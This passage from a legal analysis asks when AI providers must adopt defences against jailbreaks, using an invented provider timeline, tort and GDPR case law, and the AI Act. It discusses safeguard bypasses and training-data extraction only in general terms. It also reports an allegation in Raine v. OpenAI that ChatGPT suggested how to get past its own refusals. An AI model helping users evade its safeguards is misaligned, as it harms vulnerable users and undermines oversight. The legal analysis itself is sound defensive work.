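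These amounts, like the rest of the example, are invented. Provider B answers ten million harmless requests a day and spends $200,000 a day on computing, so the filter adds $20,000. It also wrongly refuses 50,000 requests. If each refusal costs 20 cents in lost value, that adds $10,000, for a total burden of $30,000 a day. Suppose that 200 people a day each try the attack once, and that one in every thousand who succeed causes an injury worth $1 million. Preventing one success then saves $1,000 on average. The filter reduces the number who succeed from 160 to 10, which saves $150,000 a day, five times its burden.

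The saving changes if attackers persist or switch to the adaptive attack of day 75:

| Attack used against the filter | Saving per day, one try each | Saving per day, ten tries each |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack (5% success) | $150,000 | about $120,000 |
| Adaptive attack (30% success) | $100,000 | about $5,600 |

The right-hand column treats attempts as independent, which exaggerates the benefit of persistence. In three of the four cases, going without the filter is negligent. In the fourth, almost every attacker eventually gets through, and the filter costs about five times what it saves. Account monitoring that cut people off after two tries would bring that saving back to $90,000, so whether one precaution is worthwhile can depend on whether the provider has taken another.

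The result also depends on the number of attackers. When each attacker tries the original attack once, the filter pays for itself only if there are more than 40 attackers a day. The provider may be able to estimate that number from its records, but the injured person can't without access to them.

### The German airbag decision

On 24 April 2003 the two side airbags next to the driver of a BMW went off without a collision. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge, and that the airbags had injured his carotid artery and led to a stroke. An appeal court in Jena dismissed his claim. It held that the state of the art offered no way to prevent the misfire, and that the possible improvements were elaborate and expensive. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) set this judgment aside in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von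 Airbags* (2009) and sent the case back for further findings, without itself holding BMW liable.

The federal judges required manufacturers to take every safety measure that the newest state of science and technology makes possible when the product goes on the market. The wording is nearly the same as that of the highest level in the Kalkar decision, but the standard is less strict here. A measure counts as possible only if established expert knowledge offers a solution that works in practice, which normally means a safer design is ready for series production. A manufacturer need not adopt a design that exists only as a plan or is still being tested. Like Hand, the court refused to equate this level with industry custom, which can lag behind what is possible. The German rule is more generous to manufacturers than the American one in one respect, since an expert without a prototype could hardly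 show that a design was ready for production.

The measure must also be reasonable, given its cost and the severity of the danger. The greater the danger, the more a manufacturer has to do, and a threat to life or health justifies more expense than a threat to property. Courts also consider production costs, consumers' habits, how well the altered product would sell, and how the costs compare with the benefits. An expert had described ultrasonic sensors around the car that could have prevented misfires. The appeal court had apparently dismissed them as too costly without making the findings needed to judge that. An AI provider that calls a filter too expensive would likewise have to give the court figures.

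If no safer design exists, the manufacturer must still weigh the type, extent and probability of the risk against the product's benefits to decide whether it may sell the product at all. If it may, it must generally warn users of dangers that are not common knowledge. A serious suspicion of danger to health is enough to trigger this duty. German law therefore imposes duties on providers from day 0, despite its emphasis on series production. But a warning is a weak remedy for jailbreaks because it does not protect bystanders from injury.

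BMW had recalled the car's predecessor in 1999 because of misfiring side airbags and had changed the software. The claimant's car contained a further revised version of that software. The appeal court thought that BMW could trust the repair, but the Bundesgerichtshof held that a known danger does not become undiscoverable because the manufacturer mistakenly believes it has removed it. By the same reasoning, if someone had used an adaptive attack against provider A on day 70, before anyone published one, the company could not have defended itself by saying it thought its filter had solved the problem. It could still have argued that no safer design was available.

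### Safeguards and misuse in the American AI suits

Most American suits over injuries linked to chatbots concern conversations with vulnerable users rather than attacks by outsiders, but some involve bypassed safeguards. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine are suing the maker of ChatGPT in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, who died by suicide in April 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The parents allege that their son got past some of ChatGPT's refusals in a way the chatbot had suggested. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to misuse and cited its terms of use, which forbid bypassing safeguards.

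Under section 2(b), a misuse defence depends largely on whether the provider could foresee the misuse. A clause that forbids bypassing safeguards suggests that the provider did foresee it, and once researchers have published an attack class, a provider can hardly claim that its use was unforeseeable. Misuse may still reduce the compensation of a user who was partly at fault, but it is a weaker argument against an injured bystander.

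The Raine case may not depend on whether a safer design existed. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the parents argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. This is the first of California's two tests for a design defect, and it does not require a safer alternative. The National Law Review notes that plaintiffs in the related cases also complain of inadequate testing and missing safety features, which does suggest what a better design would have contained.

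The litigation has grown quickly, but the 2026 court orders have dealt with procedure and have not decided whether a chatbot is defective because users can get round its safeguards. In February, an order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined Raine to similar suits. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August, a judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

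Two federal cases involve victims who were not the users. In April a judge declined to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the ruling concerned the overlap with state proceedings. The other case arose from the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. A published jailbreak would only partly answer that argument, because a provider can learn from it that someone will misuse the model, but not who or when.

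In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and they also allege that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. The main accusation does not depend on whether a safer design was feasible, because a company that cannot yet prevent an attack can still refrain from advertising its product as safe.

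### Providers that do not look for defences

If a provider is liable only when a defence is available, it may prefer that nobody finds one. The New Jersey Supreme Court raised this objection in *Beshada*, observing that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry invests in safety research. Jailbreaks make the problem worse because attackers can work with ordinary access, while much of the research on defences requires the model itself, usage records and a great deal of computing power, which providers control. A provider that develops a filter and then shelves it because of the cost has also created evidence for a future claimant.

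Three things weaken a provider's incentive not to research a safer design. The design can come from anyone, so a provider gains little by doing nothing while competitors and universities continue their research. Under *Feldman*, the manufacturer may have to run tests. In Germany, if no safer design exists, it can be unlawful to sell the product at all. But these rules do little if the whole industry invests too little and nobody develops the defence. In an American case, an expert can at least testify about what providers could have built, although a court has good reason to distrust predictions about a defence that nobody has tried to break. The objection is therefore most serious against the German requirement that the safer design be ready for series production. The duty to consider withdrawing a dangerous product answers the objection only if courts are willing to enforce that duty.

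### When provider B fell below the baseline

Before day 14, provider B had no safer design to adopt, unless a claimant could prove that someone should have built one sooner. An American court could find that a safer design was available from day 14, when provider A's filter was working in a real product, and then add the time a competitor reasonably needs to build its own. A German court might not find one available until day 60, because a filter tested only by its maker is not yet established expert knowledge. Both dates had passed by day 120, and the lack of guidance or a standard would not excuse provider B.

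Provider B's first remaining argument concerns timing. Both legal systems generally judge a design as of the time the product reaches the market. If provider B launched its model before day 14, the filter came too late to prove the design defective, unless the court treats a hosted model as newly supplied each time someone uses it. The claimant could still allege that provider B was negligent in running the service unchanged. German law also imposes a duty to respond to dangers that emerge after the sale, and under the airbag decision this duty applies whether or not the original defect was discoverable.

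The second argument concerns causation. If the attacker would have tried only once, the filter would very probably have prevented the injury, since it stops 75 of every 80 attempts that succeed without it (about 94%). Provider B can reply that a blocked attacker would have kept trying or switched to the adaptive attack. If the court believes this, provider B could escape liability because of an attack that nobody used against it. The best evidence on this would be the record of what the attacker did whenever the model refused.

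## The view that cost and risk decide: security under the GDPR

The customer whose personal data leaked on day 120 has to rely on the GDPR, because the product liability directive does not compensate for leaks. The GDPR requires a company's security to be appropriate to the risk, so neither the publication of an attack nor the arrival of a defence decides on its own whether the company complied. The company must reassess the risk when a new attack appears, but whether its security was appropriate also depends on what data it holds, what a leak could do to people, and what better protection would cost.

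### How a new attack enters the balance

Article 32 imposes this duty on both controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, who handle it on a controller's behalf. Both must weigh the state of the art together with cost, context and risk. The article's examples of security measures include encryption and regular testing of whether the measures work. Article 25, on data protection by design, lists the same factors but binds only controllers.

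Suppose two companies build chatbots on the same model, and the attack of day 0 works equally well on both. One chatbot gives cooking advice and stores no conversations, while the other can look up a hospital's patient records. The first company has almost no personal data to lose and may reasonably do nothing under the GDPR. The hospital has to act, but it can do so without waiting for a filter, either by disconnecting the chatbot from the records or by letting it see only the record of the patient who has logged in. Such measures are much older than the attack, and they leave little data for an attacker to steal even if a jailbreak succeeds. The GDPR can therefore require action before day 14, while nobody yet has a filter.

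It is less clear how much weight cost deserves. Schmitz treats it as a possible reason for falling short of the state of the art. SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* reports a similar view from Advocate General Pitruzzella, who advised the European Court of Justice in the case discussed below. Pitruzzella would have courts balance people's interests against the controller's economic interests and technological capacity. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, is stricter. Under its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), a controller may choose a cheaper measure if it is also effective, but the processing must respect the GDPR's principles whatever the cost.

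These positions conflict only when the one effective measure is expensive, which could easily happen with jailbreaks. Pitruzzella's reading is closer to the text, since Article 32 lists cost beside the other factors. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the EDPB's rule is less absolute than it sounds, because the principle at stake requires "appropriate security" and judging what is appropriate takes some balancing.

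### The duty to keep the assessment current

A company must keep this assessment up to date. The guidelines call the state of the art a "dynamic concept" and warn that a measure that once gave adequate protection may stop doing so. Controllers must follow technological developments, including those that create risks, and check whether their measures counter existing vulnerabilities. A newly published class of attack is clearly such a development. The duty also covers old systems, and a company that cannot bring one up to the required level must stop using it for personal data.

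In a footnote, the EDPB cites the three levels of the Kalkar decision and suggests that the state of the art, the middle level, is the technology on the market that achieves the aim most effectively. Schmitz's proposal to use the German levels in EU law therefore has some official support. On this definition, provider A's filter could become part of the state of the art on day 14, before its maturity has really been tested. Maturity matters more in engineering law. Provider B might object that the filter is not "in the market" if provider A uses it only in its own service and doesn't sell it. That objection would be weak if provider B could build a similar filter.

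The guidelines call for regular reviews but set no interval. A company that reviews its security every January could miss a new class of attack, the first defence against it and the attack that defeats that defence, all within one year. For jailbreaks, the duty to review makes sense only if important publications trigger unscheduled reviews. Many businesses that use AI models do not read such research. The guidelines recommend that suppliers tell their customers when a change in the state of the art may weaken existing measures, and that customers write this into the contract. For a shop or a clinic with a chatbot, such a clause may be the only realistic way to learn of a new attack in time.

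### The hacked tax agency and the burden of proof

In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the European Court of Justice (CJEU) decided who has to prove what after a data leak. The case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024) describes the ruling as the court's first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements. In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency's systems and published personal data. The breach affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One of them, VB, claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

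The CJEU first held, in the agency's favour, that a successful attack by outsiders does not prove that the security was inappropriate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage risks, not to eliminate them. If every breach were an infringement, it would make no sense to let controllers show that their measures had been appropriate.

The controller has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. The CJEU reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its force if victims had to prove what was wrong with an organisation's security. The controller has some discretion in choosing its measures, but a court must examine their substance in two stages. It first identifies the risks of a breach, with their likelihood and severity. It then decides whether the measures suited those risks. This includes how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice, so a filter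 that a provider bought but configured badly would not pass.

These rules raise the practical risk of ignoring a new attack class. In a GDPR claim, the provider has to explain why its security was still appropriate after the attack became public, whereas section 2(b) of the American Restatement requires the claimant to prove that a safer design existed. A convincing explanation needs evidence that someone read the research, tested the model against the attack, and made a reasoned decision. An old security audit would not help much. The CJEU held that an expert's report cannot automatically settle whether security was appropriate. It accepted that a review by an independent authority may make such a report unnecessary, but only if the review is recent.

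The judge already knows which of many published attacks succeeded, so a provider that sensibly gave priority to other threats may look careless in hindsight. Records made at the time are the best protection, though this favours large companies with staff to write them. The requirement to examine practical effects at least makes it harder for a provider to present paperwork as security.

The agency also argued that criminals, not its own staff, had caused the damage. The CJEU held that this alone does not excuse a controller, which must prove that it was "not in any way" responsible for the event. It can do so by showing that its breach of duty, if any, did not cause the damage. VB's fear could count as damage if the national court found it well founded in her circumstances. The individual sums may be small, but the agency would have owed over €3 billion if all six million people had recovered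 what VB claimed.

### Attack research and the legal status of a model

In one area, data protection authorities already tie a legal conclusion directly to attack research. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, and researchers have found ways to extract it. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data still contains personal data. The GDPR applies to the model itself unless the model is anonymous.

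Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), whether a model is anonymous depends on the case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used in training, both the likelihood that someone could extract the data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not, are insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, including the technology available at the time and its further development. The opinion cites research on extracting training data from language models, including a 2023 paper by Nasr and colleagues on models in commercial use, and describes this field as particularly dynamic.

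By this logic, a new extraction attack could mean that a model no longer counts as anonymous, even if its developer has changed nothing. This would not follow automatically, because an attack that takes a great deal of time and money may not be one that anyone is reasonably likely to use. An authority may also demand more resistance to attack from a model open to the public than from one that only employees can use, because the public model faces an unknown number of people with unknown methods.

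According to the opinion, passing tests against widely known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. The EDPB's examples include trying to make a model repeat its training data and trying to find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. A provider that passed every test would therefore have no evidence about a new class of attack that appeared the next day. Authorities should look at who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If they cannot confirm from the documentation that the provider took effective measures, they may find that it breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no one has extracted any data.

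In this passage, "state of the art" describes the attacks, while in Article 32 it describes the protection. That brings the opinion closer to the day 0 view than anything else in data protection law. But it would be wrong to apply the opinion's threshold to jailbreaks in general. A filter that lets through 5% of attempts could hardly make the likelihood of extraction insignificant, yet it might well be appropriate security under Article 32. Filters also protect only against queries. As the EDPB notes, measures on a model's outputs may do nothing to stop extraction by someone with direct access to the model. When a company publishes the weights, everyone has that access.

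### How regulators have dated security failures

Recent fines show what authorities rely on when they decide that security was out of date. The most detailed example is the British case against the outsourcing company Capita. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with the same list of factors in Article 32. In March 2023 attackers entered Capita's network through one device and took data about 6.7 million people. According to the *Penalty Notice Capita plc Capita Pension Solutions Limited* (2025) from the ICO, the British data protection authority, Capita had not separated its most powerful administrator accounts from the rest of its network, so an intruder who got hold of one could move from system to system. The ICO had proposed fines of £45 million but reduced them to £14 million after Capita admitted the infringements.

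The ICO measured Capita against published guidance. The National Cyber Security Centre, a government body, had published a recommendation to separate the accounts on 8 February 2018, and Microsoft had recommended it in 2014, more than eight years before the attack. Testers hired to look for weaknesses had reported the problem in August 2022 and in January and February 2023. The ICO considered the state of the art and the cost under separate headings. It found that many solutions were available, and accepted that they could be complex and costly in such a large network. But it expected more of Capita than of a smaller company, given its resources and the amount of data it held. One of Capita's first responses to the attack was to introduce the basis of this separation, which the ICO took as proof that it could have done so earlier.

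The ICO dated the infringement from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. The government guidance was then 106 days old, the same age as provider A's filter on day 120. This would be a weak comparison for a claimant to cite against provider B, because the ICO did not decide how long a company may take to adopt new guidance, and Microsoft had published its version of the recommendation years earlier. The testers' reports are a closer comparison to the situation after a new jailbreak. Capita fixed the fault reported in January 70 days later, on 22 March, the day the attack began. The fault first reported in August was still open.

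Capita also failed to respond promptly to an alarm. Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements following March 2023* (2025) reports that the company took 58 hours to respond effectively, although its internal target was one hour. The ICO dated this infringement from September 2022 because by then Capita was consistently missing its own targets. An AI provider that sets an internal target of assessing every new attack within two weeks should expect an authority to hold it to that target.

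The French authority CNIL also relied on what a company already knew. It fined the software company Nexpublica €1.7 million over a program used by social services. SC Media's *CNIL fines Nexpublica €1.7M over GDPR security breach* reports that in November 2022 users could see other people's documents, some of which revealed disabilities. According to the CNIL's *Data security*, most of the flaws came from ignorance of the state of the art and of basic security principles. Several audits had identified the flaws, but the company corrected them only after the breaches. The CNIL treated the company's specialisation in software as an aggravating factor, and that reasoning would apply at least as strongly to the developer of an AI model.

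The Irish authority's decision on the University of Limerick, published in March 2026, concerned even more basic omissions. Hayes Solicitors' *University of Limerick Hit with GDPR Fine After Email Security Failures* describes six breaches between November 2018 and January 2020, in which attackers used deceptive emails. The university had no multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, and had not set up standard protocols for checking where an email comes from. The best-known such protocols had been public for more than a decade when the breaches began.

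In each of these cases, the authority could point to guidance that had stood for years or to warnings in the company's own files. None of the companies lost because it had overlooked a measure that was only a few weeks old. The lack of such cases does not make a slower response to jailbreaks lawful, since authorities with limited staff naturally pursue the clearest cases first. But nobody can predict from past fines how many days a provider has to respond.

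A Danish judgment deals with the opposite problem, a known kind of leak that had no technical remedy. A regional authority had put a presentation online, and readers could reach the personal identification numbers behind one of its charts. Littler's *Missing security measures triggered GDPR fine* reports that the High Court acquitted the region on this count. The region had taken organisational measures, and no technical tool at the time could effectively detect the embedded data. This suggests that a provider does not break the GDPR merely because it lacks a filter between day 0 and day 14, as long as it takes the other measures it can. The acquittal carries less weight in a compensation claim, because Danish courts impose these fines in criminal proceedings, where the accused does not have to prove its innocence.

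### Which jailbreaks and which companies the GDPR covers

Many of the most serious jailbreaks fall outside the GDPR. A model that explains how to make a weapon usually reveals nothing about an identifiable person, so a provider can have excellent data protection and still offer a dangerous model. The GDPR matters when a jailbreak exposes other users' conversations, customer records or memorised training data. Such exposure is likely to become more common as companies connect models to email accounts and databases.

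Even then, the developer of the model may not be the company responsible. A provider that runs a chatbot for the public normally decides why and how to process its users' data, which makes it the controller. If a bank connects the same model to its customer records, the bank is normally the controller and the provider its processor. Article 32 applies to both, so the provider cannot leave security to the bank. One of the two Capita companies was fined as a processor for more than 600 pension schemes.

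The position is different when a company publishes a model's weights and a bank runs its own copy. The developer never handles the bank's data, so it is neither controller nor processor of that data. The guidelines call such a company a producer and recommend that producers warn customers about changes in the state of the art, but this recommendation is not binding. The bank must protect its data from an attack on a model that it did not build and may not know how to repair. The developer is still responsible for its own use of personal data in training, which is where the 2024 opinion matters most to it.

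### Provider B and the leaked data

If provider B hosts the model and is the controller of the customer's data, no single day in the timeline puts it below the baseline, but each event changes what it has to consider.

| Day | Effect on provider B's assessment |
|---|---|
| 0 | A leak becomes more likely, so provider B must review which data the model can reach. |
| 14 | A competitor has a working filter, which provider B must consider along with its cost. |
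| 60 | The replication makes it harder to dismiss the filter as unproven. |
| 75 | The adaptive attack reduces the filter's expected benefit and makes other measures more important. |
| 120 | Provider B must be able to show that its unchanged security was still appropriate. |

With the invented figures from the cost-benefit test, the filter costs $30,000 a day and stops 150 successful attacks, or $200 per attack. If every attacker switched to the adaptive attack, the filter would stop 100, at $300 each. VB claimed more than either amount in compensation for fear alone. If most successful attacks exposed someone's data, provider B would struggle to argue that the filter is disproportionate. If only one in a hundred did, each prevented leak would cost at least $20,000, and restricting the model's access to customer records would probably be the better choice. The GDPR leaves that choice to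 provider B, provided the resulting security is appropriate.

Provider B's main difficulty is that it changed nothing for 120 days. It might have had a defence if it had decided in writing to wait for the replication and had cut the model off from sensitive records in the meantime. Without that decision, it will struggle to prove that its security was appropriate, and the customer has a good claim if the leak caused real damage or a well-founded fear. Provider A is in a much better position. If someone had used the adaptive attack to steal data from it on day 80, five days after publication, it could have shown that it had responded quickly to the original attack and was already assessing the new one.

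Provider B's causation argument, that the attacker would have got past the filter anyway, is weaker under the GDPR because provider B has to prove that its failure did not cause the leak. Gaps in the record of the attacker's attempts therefore weaken provider B's defence, whereas in an ordinary negligence claim they would mainly weaken the claimant's case.

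## The view that a defence must be proved in practice: engineering law and the AI Act's high-risk rules

Under the GDPR, provider B has to consider provider A's filter from day 14, even though only provider A has tested it by then. Engineers usually want more evidence. In their view, a defence becomes part of the legal baseline only once experts recognise that it works and it has held up in real use.

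There are good reasons for this caution. The first test results for a new filter normally come from its maker and cover only the attacks known at the time. If the law required every provider to adopt the filter at once and it turned out to be weak, they would all share the same weakness and would have spent money that could have gone into better protection. A company should also be able to find out what the law requires before an authority fines it, and established practice is much easier to find out than the content of newly published papers.

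A new safeguard can also do harm. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to help triage emergency patients, and staff ask it 2,000 harmless questions a day. Provider A's filter would wrongly refuse ten of them. Before installing it, a careful engineer would want to know whether the refused questions tend to be the urgent ones, for instance because they mention poisons or overdoses.

### How the TeleTrusT and ENISA guideline grades a measure

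ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the German association TeleTrusT published an English edition of TeleTrusT's guideline, which ENISA announced in *What is "state of the art" in IT security?* The guideline, by Bartels and colleagues, includes a method for deciding whether a particular measure qualifies as state of the art.

An assessor begins by describing the threat, the measure that counters it and the aim it serves, such as keeping data confidential. The assessor then rates how far experts recognise the measure and how far it has been proved in practice. Together the ratings place the measure on one of three levels, modelled on those of the Kalkar decision. Low ratings on both scales mean the measure still belongs to scientific research, while high ratings on both place it among the generally accepted rules of technology. The state of the art lies in between, so a measure can reach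 it without unanimous approval or a long record.

According to TeleTrusT's guideline *State of the art*, the association uses a standardised evaluation and invites public discussion when it updates the document. The guideline is described there as a starting point that cannot replace an assessment of the individual case. It has no legal force, but Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) reports that auditors, purchasers and supervisors frequently refer to it. TeleTrusT published an updated German edition in June 2025.

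Graded in this way, the filter of the example case would probably rise as follows:

| Day | Recognition by experts | Proof in practice | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Low: only provider A vouches for it | Low: it has just gone into use | Scientific research |
| 60 | Medium: outsiders have replicated the result | Low to medium: one provider has used it for 46 days | State of the art, but only just |
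| 400 | High: official guidance lists it | Medium to high against the original attack, low against the adaptive one | State of the art against the original attack |

The grade for day 14 conflicts with the guideline's remark that a measure normally becomes state of the art when it goes on sale. Firewalls and encryption products usually go through long development and trials before sale, so both tests tend to give the same result. A jailbreak filter can go into service two weeks after the attack it targets, and its arrival on the market then proves very little, so the two scales are the better guide here.

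By day 400, the grade depends on which attack the assessor considers. Guidance that recommended the filter without naming the attack would make the filter look better than it is.

### German IT security law and the NIS2 directive

Under Germany's critical infrastructure rules, long contained in section 8a of the BSI Act, operators "should" comply with the state of the art. In German administrative law, this means they must comply unless their case is unusual. The cost must not be out of proportion to the consequences of a failure. The government's explanatory notes to its 2015 proposal for these rules described the state of the art as advanced methods whose practical suitability appears assured. The notes referred to technical standards and to comparable methods already tried successfully.

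This definition only partly supports the demand for evidence from practice. A measure's suitability can appear assured after a good trial, long before most of the profession has adopted it. The Kalkar decision also set the state of the art above the level of measures already confirmed in practice. Anyone who insists on a long record of successful use is therefore applying the generally accepted rules of technology rather than the state of the art.

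The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers many more organisations, from hospitals to cloud computing services. Article 21 requires them to take appropriate and proportionate security measures. When choosing these measures, they must consider the state of the art alongside cost and, where applicable, relevant European and international standards. The GDPR also treats the state of the art as one factor among several. Schmitz describes a similar duty of appropriate and proportionate measures in the first NIS directive. Germany kept its stricter "should" when it implemented NIS2 in December 2025. An organisation that finds it has fallen short of Article 21 must correct this without undue delay, so a provider would have to install a filter promptly once the duty covered it.

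NIS2 applies to an AI provider only if the company operates in one of the listed sectors, for example as a cloud provider. The directive protects the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data and services. A jailbreak that exposes customer records threatens confidentiality. One that only gets a chatbot to explain something dangerous fits the directive poorly, although a lawyer could argue that it compromises the integrity of the service.

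### What "generally acknowledged" adds

The best textual support for this view is in medical-device law and the AI Act, which both refer to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, manufacturers must take account of it when they control risks and weigh the remaining risks against the benefits. In ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, the phrase means what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most technologically advanced solution. This is a lower level than the one used by Bartels and colleagues, who define the state of the art as the best-performing measure on the market.

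Article 8 of the AI Act uses the same phrase for high-risk AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed sensitive uses such as assessing creditworthiness or university applicants. Providers must meet the Act's requirements while taking into account the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art in AI and related technologies. The German version uses *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*, which combines "generally acknowledged" from the lowest German level with "state of the art" from the middle one.

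Elsewhere the AI Act uses the shorter phrase. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires "state-of-the-art" security for sensitive data that companies use to detect bias, but refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in a provision on what suppliers must give to providers of high-risk systems. Legislators do not always choose their words so carefully, and the Medical Device Regulation itself omits "generally acknowledged" in its rule on software development. Still, the extra words most naturally read as lowering the standard somewhat, because a defence known only to a few specialists is not generally acknowledged.

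That reading gives providers less protection than it may seem to. Article 8 requires them to take the state of the art into account, but doesn't make it the limit of what they must do. The state of the art also covers knowledge about AI in general, including knowledge of attacks. An attack that works on several companies' models may become generally acknowledged long before any defence does. A court could then excuse a provider for not using an immature filter but still fault it for ignoring the attack.

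### The duties in Articles 9 and 15

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a continuous risk-management process. The process covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and must account for what the provider learns after the sale. A newly published attack class should therefore be covered in the next assessment. But the article applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it allows some risk to remain if that risk is acceptable.

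Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle. The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article lists attacks specific to AI, such as manipulated training data, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". It does not name jailbreaks, but Nolte and colleagues class them as a cybersecurity matter and read "model flaws" as flaws that let someone exploit a vulnerability specific to AI. The objection that a paying customer is not an unauthorised third party is weak, because the customer has no authorisation to get round the safeguards.

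The duty is also limited to technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which must include measures against the listed attacks only "where appropriate". Nolte and colleagues read this wording as an acknowledgement that nobody can anticipate every attack or guarantee protection against adaptive ones. They also note that the neighbouring duty on accidental errors requires a system to be "as resilient as possible". For deliberate attacks it need only be "resilient", perhaps because a provider has less control over outsiders than over its own mistakes.

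The qualifiers still require providers to make a decision. Nolte and colleagues explain that providers must keep updating their view of the appropriate level as the state of the art changes, and must assess the system's individual components as well as its overall performance. A provider that rejects a filter therefore needs a reason that relates to its own system. The Act also requires a system to perform "consistently", which is difficult for filters. On day 75, the best available attack on provider A's filter became six times as successful, although provider A had changed nothing. Nolte and colleagues suggest that one could measure consistency by how much performance varies over time, but the Act sets no limit on that variation.

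A recent addition to the AI Act is more demanding. It prohibits certain systems that can produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if they lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date. According to the preamble of the 2026 regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The preamble thus requires proof that the safeguards work in the particular product, without waiting for general acknowledgement. It also says that when someone reports a way round them, the provider must correct the problem as far as is reasonable for that system, so a published jailbreak can require a provider to act straight away.

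### The limits of securing the model itself

In *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, examined whether providers could meet the Act's planned cybersecurity requirement. They concluded that the state of the art for securing AI models has limits. With some newer technologies, a provider could not comply by protecting the model alone and would have to reduce the risk elsewhere in the system. For some high-risk uses, even that might not be enough without new controls of proven effectiveness.

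Even if no better protection exists, a system with unacceptable remaining risk does not comply, so providers may not sell it. Providers may decline to use an unproven filter, but the same requirement of proof prevents them from relying on one to justify an otherwise unsafe product.

The finding also shifts attention to older safeguards around the model, such as requiring a doctor's approval before a chatbot can change a prescription. But Article 15 mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity, and Nolte and colleagues think it is unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures. The article may therefore not cover identity checks on customers or staff reviews of suspicious accounts, although both can help against jailbreaks.

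### The missing standard and the postponed duties

Harmonised standards could settle much of this uncertainty. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025. The Joint Research Centre warned soon after the Act's adoption that creating a standard from scratch can take a long time, because many groups have to agree.

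The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in early December 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the version sent to national standards bodies in May, covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Its definition of direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a system instructions that conflict with its intended use, covers many jailbreaks. The clause on threats to generative models is only about a page long. Other clauses cover which events trigger new tests, how much testers should assume an attacker knows, and when a result is acceptable. These clauses could matter more for jailbreaks than any list of approved filters, because they can apply to attacks discovered after the committee wrote them.

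The draft acknowledges that techniques differ in maturity. A provider that cannot reasonably use one may choose an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This fits the view that immature defences should not be compulsory, but it also lets each provider judge maturity first, and an authority checks the reasons later, if at all.

The Institute for Standardization of Serbia (2026) lists a twelve-week ballot from 7 May for CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, which is planned for publication on 12 January 2027. Publication alone does not create the presumption of compliance. Under the exceptional procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard that receives a favourable ballot skips the final vote, and the committee deals with comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 follows this route, a known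 weakness in its rules on jailbreaks could remain in the first edition, and outsiders may struggle to see why. In late November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in this process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, the reasons include the late arrival of standards and of national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally stay outside these duties until their design changes significantly. Providers could therefore have a reason to avoid significant design changes, though adding a filter would probably not count as one.

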